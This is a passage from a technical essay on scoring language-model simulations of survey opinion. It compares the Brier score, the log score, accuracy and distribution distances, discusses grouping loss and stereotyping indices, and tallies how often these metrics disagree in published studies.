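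The poor prediction looks better on both the raw score and skill against equal shares, because equal shares are a very weak baseline when nearly everyone agrees. Using the true shares as the baseline reverses the order. Researchers rarely know the true shares exactly, but a large earlier survey can provide a close estimate.

If the aim is only to predict a group's shares and the survey is large, the researcher can avoid ratios and report the distance that corresponds to the score. For the Brier score, this is the squared distance, which is 0 for the perfect prediction and 0.08 for the other prediction.

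Predictions for individuals need a baseline, since nobody can observe the distribution behind each person's answer. A baseline that gives every answer an equal share tests whether a model's predictions contain any information about the question. The population's shares test whether the predictions distinguish between people, and a demographic baseline tests whether they do so beyond age, sex and party. A model can have high skill against equal shares and none against demographics, so a skill score is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

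## Whether a good score rules out stereotyping

A simulation can misrepresent groups by exaggerating the differences between them, for instance by having nearly all women support a policy and nearly all men oppose it when the real difference is small. It can also give every member of a group the same prediction, ignoring differences within the group. Proper scoring rules penalise exaggeration, though sometimes only slightly. Identical predictions can score quite well if they match the actual share of the group that holds each opinion.

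### Exaggerated differences

Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men support a cap on rents, and there are as many women as men. A model predicts 80% support among women and 20% among men. Its total for the population is 50%, which is exactly right, so any distance between the predicted and real population shares is zero. Scoring person by person gives a different result:

| Predicted support (women, men) | Top-answer accuracy | Brier score | Log score | Variance explained by sex |
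|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% (true shares) | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.688 | 1% |
| 60%, 40% | 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 4% |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0% |
| 80%, 20% | 0.55 | 0.620 | 0.847 | 36% |

In the last column, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so the variance across all answers is 0.25. The true group averages are each 0.05 from the overall average, so sex explains 0.05² / 0.25 = 1% of the variance. In the 80/20 model, it explains 0.30² / 0.25 = 36%.

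Top-answer accuracy ranks the 80/20 model above a model that says 50% for everyone, while the Brier and log scores rank it far below.

Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. The 60/40 model doubles the real difference between women and men, yet it has the same Brier score as the model that erases the difference, because both are five points off for each sex. Most of either score comes from disagreement among people of the same sex, which no model could predict from sex alone. A model with a Brier score only 0.01 above the lowest possible could put women at 62% and men at 38%, a difference of 24 points instead of 10. A researcher who cares about group differences therefore has to compare the predicted differences directly with the real ones.

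A simulation should match the real difference between groups, even when that difference is large. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Fortune 500 executives, 90% of whom were men in 2024. A simulation that made half of them women would avoid a stereotype but be less accurate.

### One prediction for the whole group

The model that predicts 55% for women and 45% for men has the best scores in the table and is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell any two women apart. Suppose half of each sex rents and the other half owns a home, and that support for the rent cap depends heavily on this:

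| True support | Tenants | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 20% |
| Men | 80% | 10% |

A model that predicted these four figures would have a Brier score of 0.25, about half the 0.495 of the model that uses only sex. The difference between them is *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, split the average penalty under a strictly proper score into three parts:

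average penalty = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is the calibration error in Murphy's decomposition, and irreducible loss is what remains when a model predicts each person's true probabilities. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among people who received the same prediction. For the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between each person's true probabilities and the average for everyone with that prediction. In Murphy's terms, it is the resolution the model would gain by predicting each person's true probabilities.

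| Predictions | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for women, 20% for men | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.620 |
| 50% for everyone | 0 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| 55% for women, 45% for men | 0 | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| By sex and housing | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

Correcting the 80/20 model with survey data would remove its calibration loss, but the corrected model would still be wrong by 35 points about every person. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a medical example. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, 60% of them have it, but the group could include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

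Whether the model is at fault depends on what the prompt contained. If the prompt gave only each person's sex, 55% and 45% are the best possible predictions, the grouping loss is zero, and the whole 0.495 is irreducible. If the prompt also mentioned housing, the model failed to use it. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes grouping loss as the gap between the information available and the information used.

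Nobody can observe each person's true probabilities, but a researcher can estimate a minimum for the grouping loss by taking everyone who received the same prediction, splitting them by another characteristic, and comparing their answers. If a model gives all women the same prediction, but 90% of the tenants and 20% of the homeowners among them say yes, it missed at least that difference. Small subgroups can differ by chance, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct the estimate for this. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence in their own answers, both for groups the researchers defined in advance and for groups an algorithm found.

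This matters to a campaign that wants to find supporters, or to a researcher who wants to know how housing affects opinion, but not to a pollster who only wants the shares among women and men. If a simulation draws each woman's answer at random with a 55% chance of yes, the simulated women disagree with each other as much as real women do, but the tenants and homeowners among them would support the rent cap equally.

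### Errors about small groups

An average over the population also gives small groups very little weight. If a group makes up 2% of the sample and a model's prediction for it is 40 points off, the error adds 0.0064 to the overall Brier score. A 6-point error for everybody would add slightly more, 0.0072.

Such groups are often the reason for using a simulation, because they are the hardest to reach with a survey. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 language models against a large US election survey. The models relied heavily on each respondent's party and performed substantially worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. We would expect this if a model infers opinions mainly from party, because it will misjudge people whose other characteristics are more typical of the other party.

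In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, simulated approval of Donald Trump was off by about 4 points overall but by more than 10 points on average within subgroups. Some of the difference is probably sampling error, because survey figures are less certain for small groups.

One remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list instead of only on average. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. The two errors can cancel out, leaving the model calibrated overall. For opinions, the list might include overlapping groups such as Black respondents, Republicans and Black Republicans. This check would reveal the 40-point error if the group is on the list and has enough respondents. With 25 respondents in a group,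 the standard error of its real share can be as large as 10 points.

### A test on two surveys

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured individual accuracy, population shares and group differences in the same simulations. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey (2016 to 2024) and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. For each question, they sampled about 100 real respondents and described them to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. All four are older than today's best models. The American descriptions included party, political views, age, sex, race, education and region. The international ones gave country, age group, sex, education and urban or rural residence.

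The researchers used one prompt to ask for the person's answer and another to ask for the probability of every option, and ran each prompt twice. They compared the results with four baselines fitted to other respondents: the most common answer, a demographic lookup, logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The lookup uses a broader group if it finds fewer than 20 people with the same characteristics.

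These are the results on the American questions when the models stated probabilities:

| American questions | Accuracy | Log score | Brier score | Jensen–Shannon, whole population | Median stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 0.81 | 0.50 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.017 | +0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.011 | +0.059 |
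| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2% | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.016 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.023 | +0.026 |

Sonnet tied with the lookup on accuracy but had a worse log score. Giving every option an equal share would have scored about 0.97, and Sonnet achieved roughly 80% of the lookup's improvement over that. The paper gives a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy but not for the difference in log score, so the 0.03 gap in log score could be partly chance. The best baseline was logistic regression, which was right 62.2% of the time. Llama 8B's results are unreliable because 57% of its responses were unusable.

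On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they gave single answers and at most 28% when they stated probabilities. Sonnet's Brier score was also clearly worse than the lookup's (0.81 against 0.74), but its log score was only slightly worse (1.88 against 1.85). The gap in log score may be small because the lookup gave some answers a probability of zero. Eleven of the questions use a ten-point scale, and in a sample of a few dozen people, there will often be some answers that nobody chose. Unless the researchers smoothed the lookup's predictions, the log score would penalise it heavily whenever a new respondent gave one of those answers.

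The researchers also calculated the Wasserstein distance, which they call the earth mover's distance, between each predicted distribution and the person's single answer. On the American questions, the models scored 0.76 to 0.83 and the baseline 0.73 or 0.74, where lower is better. A Wasserstein distance to a single answer favours concentrated predictions, so this measure isn't a sound check on the other results.

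For the population as a whole, the stated probabilities were quite accurate. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real shares among Americans was 0.011 to 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. Sonnet would have scored well on a benchmark that measured only this divergence.

#### The stereotyping index

To measure group differences, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in answers group membership explains, which statisticians call η² (eta squared). Their *stereotyping index* is the model's figure minus the human one:

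Δη² = η²(model) − η²(people).

In the rent example, the 80/20 model's index is 0.36 − 0.01 = +0.35. The median index was positive for all four models on both surveys. In one extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among people, but up to 67% in the simulations. In another, they explained about 10% of the variance in opinions on whether men should work while women look after the home among people, and 60% to 69% in the simulations.

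The index treats answers as numbers, so it covers only questions with ordered options. The American set had three such questions. For the others, the researchers used Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories, which was also higher in both Claude models than among people.

The larger Claude model had a higher index than the smaller one on both surveys. But a low index isn't necessarily good, because a model that ignored the descriptions would show no stereotyping. Llama 8B had the lowest index on the American questions and was also the least accurate model.

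Sample size probably makes the typical index too high. The researchers calculated the human η² from thousands of respondents but the model's from about 100 people per question, and in a small sample, groups differ by chance. If 100 people fall into seven political categories and politics has no effect on their answers, η² still averages about 6%. The paper describes no correction for this. Chance may account for a good part of a median index of 0.10 or less, though it can't explain a figure of 67%. The researchers could make the comparison fair by calculating the human η² from the same 100 people's real answers.

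Asking a model for a single answer can also raise the index. If a model's probabilities matched the true shares in the rent example but it gave only the most likely answer for each person, its index would be +0.99. The single-answer format is probably not the main cause of the results, because the index was also positive when the models output probabilities.

#### Choosing a segment

The researchers also tested what would happen to a marketing team that used the simulations to decide which segment of the population to target. For each question and characteristic, they looked for the segment with the largest share of people at the high end of the scale, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest segments. These are Sonnet's results with single answers:

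| | American questions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of simulated gap to real gap | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Simulation picks the wrong segment | 50% | 72% |

In 28% of comparisons on the World Values Survey, Sonnet predicted a gap of at least 25 points when the real gap was 10 points or less. For Haiku and Llama 70B, the figure was up to 41%.

Small samples also affect these numbers. If 20% of every segment in the population holds some view, and a sample of 100 people is split equally among seven segments, the highest and lowest segments in the sample will typically differ by nearly 30 points. Even a perfect simulation would produce some large gaps that don't exist in the population. Picking the wrong segment is also a minor error when the segments hardly differ.

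Some errors are much too large for this explanation. Education groups actually differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, but in Sonnet's simulation they differed by 74 points (confidence interval 60 to 86). A team that relied on the simulation could have built a campaign around a large divide that doesn't exist.

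### Exaggeration and flattening together

Chen and colleagues present their finding as the opposite of the common worry that language models "flatten" groups. But flattening can mean making different groups look alike or making members of the same group look alike, and the best-known evidence is about the second.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. Most of the questions asked for free text, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. They collected 100 responses from each group and each model, and measured variety by the share of distinct words and phrases and by how far apart the responses were in meaning. The models' responses were less varied than the human participants'.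 For some identities, such as people with impaired vision, the models' responses were also closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote.

Alike members and a high stereotyping index can easily occur together, because η² divides the variance between groups by the total variance. It rises if the groups move apart, and it also rises if the people within each group become more alike. Take two equally large groups, A and B, answering on a five-point scale:

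| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in A | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 2.8 |
| People in B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Simulated A | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Simulated B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 3.2 |

The simulation gets both group averages right, and therefore the difference between them. But group membership explains 20% of the variance in the simulation (0.04 out of 0.20) and only 2.5% among people (0.04 out of 1.60), so the stereotyping index is +0.175. The index is positive because the simulated answers vary too little within each group. To identify this error, a researcher needs to report the gap between groups and the spread within them separately.

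A test in Baltimore shows both effects in real data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before anyone put them to residents in that year's survey, so the model could not have memorised the results. Each of the 1,271 simulated respondents had a real person's demographics and answers to 258 earlier questions. Even so, the average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for people, and every simulated respondent answered that they never ride a bicycle.

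The simulation was good at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, and in which direction (a rank correlation of 0.88). It was worse at predicting the size of the gap, which averaged about 0.45 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.29 among people over the 21 questions on which the simulated answers varied.

Much of that exaggeration comes from the smaller standard deviations in the simulation. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the average gap is about 0.11 in the simulation and 0.09 in the real data. On whether local businesses reflect residents' preferences, the simulated gap is larger in standard deviations (0.68 against 0.55), but both gaps are about 0.14 on the original scale. Other simulated gaps were too large by either measure. For example, the simulated difference between city and county on whether vacant lots are a problem was nearly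 twice the real one on the original scale.

Simulations don't always exaggerate group differences, either. The simulated differences between conservatives and liberals were about as small as the real ones (0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations on average), but they appeared on the wrong questions. Most of the questions were about everyday matters such as travel and open windows, so political stereotypes had little opportunity to appear.

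According to Smith, Pew's synthetic respondents both exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

The evidence of stereotyping in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* is weaker. On average, the full twins' answers differed by 0.132 of the scale from those of twins given only demographics, and by 0.252 from the real people's. The researchers conclude that the twins relied too much on demographics. The comparison shows that giving the twins hundreds of extra answers changed their predictions fairly little, but it doesn't show that the predicted differences between demographic groups were too large. Random variation in people's answers, which no twin could match, also increases the twins' distance from the real answers.

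#### Is the training objective to blame?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the penalty developers use when they first train a language model on text. They argue that it removes variety by rewarding the more likely output. But cross-entropy is the log score, which is strictly proper and very heavily penalises a model for leaving out a minority.

They also argue, more convincingly, that text on the internet rarely identifies its author's demographic group, and that when a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. A model can therefore learn the right distribution for text that mentions a group and still have the wrong one for the group's own opinions. Later training to act as an assistant is another plausible cause of reduced variety, as the comparison of base and tuned models in *SimBench* suggests.

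#### A check that needs no human data

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup, and that their answers for large groups don't match their answers for the subgroups within them.

The rent example shows why these two problems go together. Suppose a model always predicts that everyone in a group holds its majority opinion. It predicts 100% support among women, because 55% of them are in favour. When asked separately about women who rent and women who own their homes, it predicts 100% and 0%, which implies that 50% of all women support the cap. Support among women can't be both 100% and 50%, and a researcher who knows the sizes of the subgroups can find this contradiction without surveying anyone. Passing this check proves little, since a model that predicted 50% for every group would also pass.

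## Whether the choice of score changes the verdict on real models

Examples in which two scores disagree are easy to invent, but real models may seldom differ in the ways those examples require. Only experiments can show how often the choice of score matters. Several studies scored the same models with two or more measures and reported enough detail to count how often the measures ranked models in a different order.

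### Two distances and a uniform guess

Grief-Albert and colleagues collected both simulated answers (100 per question) and stated shares from three base models and their post-trained, or assistant, versions. The 59 Pew questions had four options each, and the models predicted the answers of the US public and of six groups, such as Protestants and very liberal people. With three pairs of models and seven populations, there are 21 comparisons. These are the average distances from the human shares (lower is better):

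| | Simulated answers: total variation | Simulated answers: Wasserstein | Stated shares: total variation | Stated shares: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
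| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Equal shares for all options | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

Both distances support the same conclusion about training. For simulated answers, the base model was better in all 21 comparisons under both distances. For stated shares, the post-trained model was usually better, and the better model was the same under both distances in 19 of the 21 comparisons.

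The distances disagree about whether the base models' simulated answers are any good. By Wasserstein distance, they beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. By total variation, they beat it in only 11. The verdict therefore depends on the distance in nine cases. An invented question shows how this can happen:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Total variation | Wasserstein |
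|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 15% | 65% | 15% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Uniform guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The model puts 35% of people in the wrong place, but only one step away. The uniform guess misplaces fewer people but puts many of them two or three steps away. The model is therefore better for estimating roughly where opinion lies, while the uniform guess would be better for estimating the exact share answering "a great deal".

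Two of the nine reversals depend on differences in total variation of 0.005 or less, which could easily be chance with 59 questions. In the other seven, the uniform guess leads by 0.012 to 0.049. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that the choices of distance and baseline can both change whether a model seems representative, as they do together here.

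The study also measured how much the six groups differed. Compared with the differences among real people, those in the post-trained models' simulated answers were about twice as large, and those in the base models' answers were about 70% as large. The base models' true figure is probably lower, because each group's shares came from only about 80 usable answers per question, and chance variation in small samples makes groups look more different than they are.

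### Accuracy and the Brier score

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 language models ten facts about each of 160,000 Americans in a census survey and asked whether the person's income was above $50,000. Predicting income has the same structure as predicting opinions, because people with the same description differ and even a perfect model must be unsure. The researchers took each prediction from the probabilities of the answer letters A and B. Their Brier score counts only one of the two outcomes, so always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

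| | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 68% | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 76% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 38% | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 62% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 70% | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 69% | 0.27 | 0.86 |

AUC is the chance that a random person with an income above $50,000 gets a higher predicted probability than a random person with an income below it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a conventional logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people reached 0.79, so most of the language models ranked people by income well, but their probabilities were much worse. Base models gave almost everyone a probability near 50%, while instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The tuned Llama 3 70B was on average 22 percentage points more confident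 than its accuracy justified, and the base version was 7 points less confident than it should have been.

In five of the study's eight pairs of base and tuned models, the same version did better on both accuracy and the Brier score. Different versions did better on each measure in two pairs, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 8B, and accuracy was tied in the remaining pair. The reversal for Llama 3 8B matters little in practice, because neither version was usable as it stood. About 37% of people in the test earned more than $50,000, so predicting 37% for everyone would have been right 63% of the time with a Brier score of about 0.23, better than either version on both measures. The reversal for Mixtral matters more, because both versions beat that prediction on both measures.

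Both reversals disappeared when the researchers asked the models for a numerical probability. The tuned version then had better accuracy and a better Brier score in both pairs. One new reversal appeared, between two versions of Gemma 2B that ranked people no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50). Asking for a number also improved most tuned models' calibration, and GPT-4o mini's calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05. So the disagreement between the scores came largely from how the researchers extracted the probabilities.

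*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) extended this work to 31 datasets with two tuned models. It again found poor calibration but often useful rankings. In many datasets, however, the predictions were either too high or too low across the whole range. Unlike overconfidence, this error wouldn't be fixed by making the predictions less extreme.

#### Likes on a news site

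A study from 2026 comes closer to opinions. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, predicted whether users of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given at least three of their earlier reactions. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 users. The researchers tried two sizes of the open model Ministral 3, before and after fine-tuning on other users' reactions, and a simple baseline that predicts each user's past share of likes. Always predicting 50% again scores 0.25:

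| | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.549 |
| Ministral 3B | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.613 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.587 |
| Ministral 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.188 | 0.760 |
| Ministral 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.825 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger 8B model was more accurate than the smaller one but had a worse Brier score. This was partly because it was overconfident, giving its answers an average probability of 72% when they were wrong, compared with 75% when they were right. But it also had a lower AUC, which means it was worse at telling likes from dislikes. Its higher accuracy came from a better balance between the two answers, so accuracy was the misleading measure here.

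Neither model was worth using before fine-tuning. About 61% of all reactions in the dataset were likes, so always predicting a like would probably have been more accurate than either model without fine-tuning, and more accurate than the researchers' own baseline. Fine-tuning improved every measure, and the fine-tuned 8B model scored best on all of them.

The researchers also found that longer histories made the original 8B model more accurate but less confident. They treat this as more evidence that accuracy and confidence diverge. But for a model that starts out far too confident, this change is an improvement because it brings confidence closer to accuracy.

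They conclude that they can't compute a Brier score for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite because its provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, so they report only its accuracy (68.7%). But they could have asked the model to state a probability, or drawn two answers per case and used the two-draw formula.

### Correcting predictions with human data

If poor calibration causes many reversals, correcting it should make the choice of model and score less important. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple correction on 92 questions from three surveys. For example, if a model predicts that 60% of a group trust doctors "a lot" and the survey finds 25%, the pair (60%, 25%) becomes one training example for a regression. Every other answer option supplies another pair. The fitted regression converts predicted shares into estimates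 of the survey shares. The researchers then apply it to new questions and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

They measured success by Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA score, on which higher is better. The correction helped in 94.8% of the combinations of dataset, model and prompting method, and the average gain was 16.3 points. These are the averages for the five main models when the prompt included no demographic information:

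| How the model made its prediction | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers to the same prompt | 64.0% | 84.6% |
| Five answers to reworded prompts | 64.1% | 84.6% |
| Stated distribution | 80.1% | 85.1% |

Before the correction, asking models to state a distribution was far better than collecting their answers. After it, neither the method nor the choice of model mattered much.

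Part of this improvement may have nothing to do with the information in the models' predictions. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had a corrected score of exactly 80.3%, although their original scores ranged from 46.5% to 75.3%. This would be very unlikely if the corrected predictions still depended on the originals. The regression probably gave every option the same value regardless of its input, which becomes a uniform guess after rescaling. Uniform guesses score relatively well on this measure, so the correction could raise the score by discarding what the model had predicted. On the other two surveys, the corrected scores still varied between models, so those predictions probably kept some information from the originals.

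The correction also lowered the scores for some groups. Averaged over the five models, Central Africa's score rose from 69.7% to 81.1%, but Northern Europe's fell from 86.2% to 84.1%.

Kambhatla and colleagues found that between one and ten examples were usually enough to fit the regression. Each example is one group's full set of answer shares on another question, not one person's answer, so measuring it normally takes a survey of many people.

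A few answers to the new question would help much less. Suppose a model's predictions for evenly split yes/no questions are typically 10 points off. A survey of 25 people also has a typical error of 10 points, and the best weighted average of the two is off by about 7 points. With only five people, the best average is still off by about 9 points. Answers to other questions are more useful than a handful of new respondents if the model makes the same kind of mistake on every question, because one correction works for every new question.

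### Individuals and groups

Accuracy for individuals and distance for groups measure different things, so they can disagree even when a model's probabilities are well judged. Ahnert and colleagues compared seven ways of questioning a model with the common method of reading first-token probabilities. For individuals they used the macro F1 score, which is similar to accuracy but gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. On the 2016 American election survey, three of the seven methods significantly improved this score but significantly worsened the total variation distance for subgroups. One of these three made the model reason before choosing a single answer.

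On the other three surveys, no method significantly improved one measure while worsening the other. The American reversals may also be partly due to how the researchers handled unusable responses. They counted these as wrong answers when they scored individuals, but left out runs with more than 10% unusable responses when they compared groups, so the two results don't cover exactly the same simulations.

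*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers described real people to language models and gradually added more of each person's earlier answers or social media posts. The four tasks included predicting which party Germans feel closest to and what people think of immigration. Across three models, the researchers lengthened the descriptions in 69 steps. Accuracy and total variation distance improved or worsened together in most of these steps, but in 18 (26%) one improved while the other got worse.

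Most of these disagreements are small. Both measures changed by more than 5% of their previous value in only five of the 18 steps. But in one of those five, when Qwen3-235B received the first fifth of each German's profile, its accuracy at predicting individuals more than doubled, from 12.5% to 30.6%. Yet the total variation distance between its predicted party shares and the real ones grew slightly, from 0.27 to 0.29.

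The researchers also recalculated the group results for the party question with three other distances. All four showed the same broad benefit from longer descriptions, but they didn't rank the models in the same order. These are the results with full profiles:

| | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.154 | 0.032 | 0.323 | 0.496 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.397 | 0.628 |
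| Qwen3-8B | 0.315 | 0.067 | 0.478 | 0.464 |

Qwen3-8B is clearly last on three distances and first on KL, probably because the larger models, with nine parties to choose from, gave some small party almost no supporters, which KL penalises heavily. The ranking may also depend on how the researchers handled shares of exactly zero. The Wasserstein column means little because the parties have no agreed order.

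#### Tests that are too small

In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict whether people's attitudes were positive, neutral or negative. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was right 42.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 31.5%, but Claude's Wasserstein distance was slightly lower, and therefore better (1.12 against 1.18). Among the eight general-purpose models, ranking by accuracy and ranking by distance give different orders for 13 of the 28 pairs, close to the 14 expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

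This is weak evidence that the measures conflict. The accuracy figures come from 3,338 test cases, while the group distances come from only 36, so chance could have reordered models with similar distances. Clearer evidence comes from fine-tuning, which raised the accuracy of three small models by 12 to 17 points over prompting with examples but changed their distances by no more than 0.013. A large gain in accuracy on individuals may therefore not improve predictions of group shares.

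Scores that combine several measures have the same weakness. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) rated simulations of 100 people on several aspects of realism. MiniMax M3 came first with 0.813 and MiniMax M2.7 second with 0.809, but removing one component put M2.7 first. On two of the components, a second sample of 100 real people scored only 0.56 and 0.53, so a language model could beat real people on them by luck.

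### How often the verdict changes

The table counts agreements and reversals in these experiments:

| Study | What it scored | Agreement | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Base against post-trained models, simulated answers | Total variation and Wasserstein: 21 of 21 | None |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Base against post-trained models, stated shares | Total variation and Wasserstein: 19 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
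| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Base models against a uniform guess | Total variation and Wasserstein: 12 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Cruz and colleagues | Base against tuned models, answer letters | Accuracy and Brier: 5 of 8, with one tie | 2 of 8 |
| Schwager and colleagues | Smaller against larger model | Accuracy, Brier and AUC after fine-tuning | Accuracy against Brier and AUC before it |
| Ahnert and colleagues | Seven ways of questioning, four surveys | Total variation and Jensen–Shannon: similar trends | F1 against group distance: 3 of 28 |
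| Wang and colleagues | Longer descriptions of people | Accuracy and total variation: about three quarters of 69 steps | 18 of 69 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three models, full profiles | Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein | KL against the other three |
| Lin and colleagues | Eight models, examples in the prompt | Accuracy and Wasserstein: 15 of 28 pairs | 13 of 28 pairs |

These studies are not a random sample, and their comparisons differ too much to average. Still, two distances between whole distributions rarely disagree about which of two models is better, unless one of the distances is KL. In *SimBench*, for example, total variation and Jensen–Shannon agree closely. Disagreement about whether a model beats a simple baseline is much more common, because weak models often score close to that baseline. Accuracy conflicts with a measure of probabilities or group shares in roughly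 a tenth to a half of the comparisons.

Overconfidence explains most of the reversals between accuracy and the Brier score, and probably the one involving KL. It is also consistent with the SubjSim experiment, in which DPO training improved total variation but made KL much worse. Ordered scales explain the nine reversals in comparisons with the uniform guess. Ordinary noise from small samples is the likeliest reason for many of the reversals in *AlignSurvey*. Wasserstein and total variation favor concentrated predictions when few people answer, but none of the reversals clearly comes from this. The reversals between individual accuracy and group shares occur because a model can improve at either task without improving at the other.

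The scores disagree most sharply with measures of properties they leave out. In Chen and colleagues' American results, accuracy, the log score and the Brier score ranked the four models in the same order, apart from ties, and the stereotyping index ranked them in exactly the opposite order. Libovický found a similar reversal between comparisons based on average answers and those based on correlations among answers. Switching distances would not have revealed either problem.
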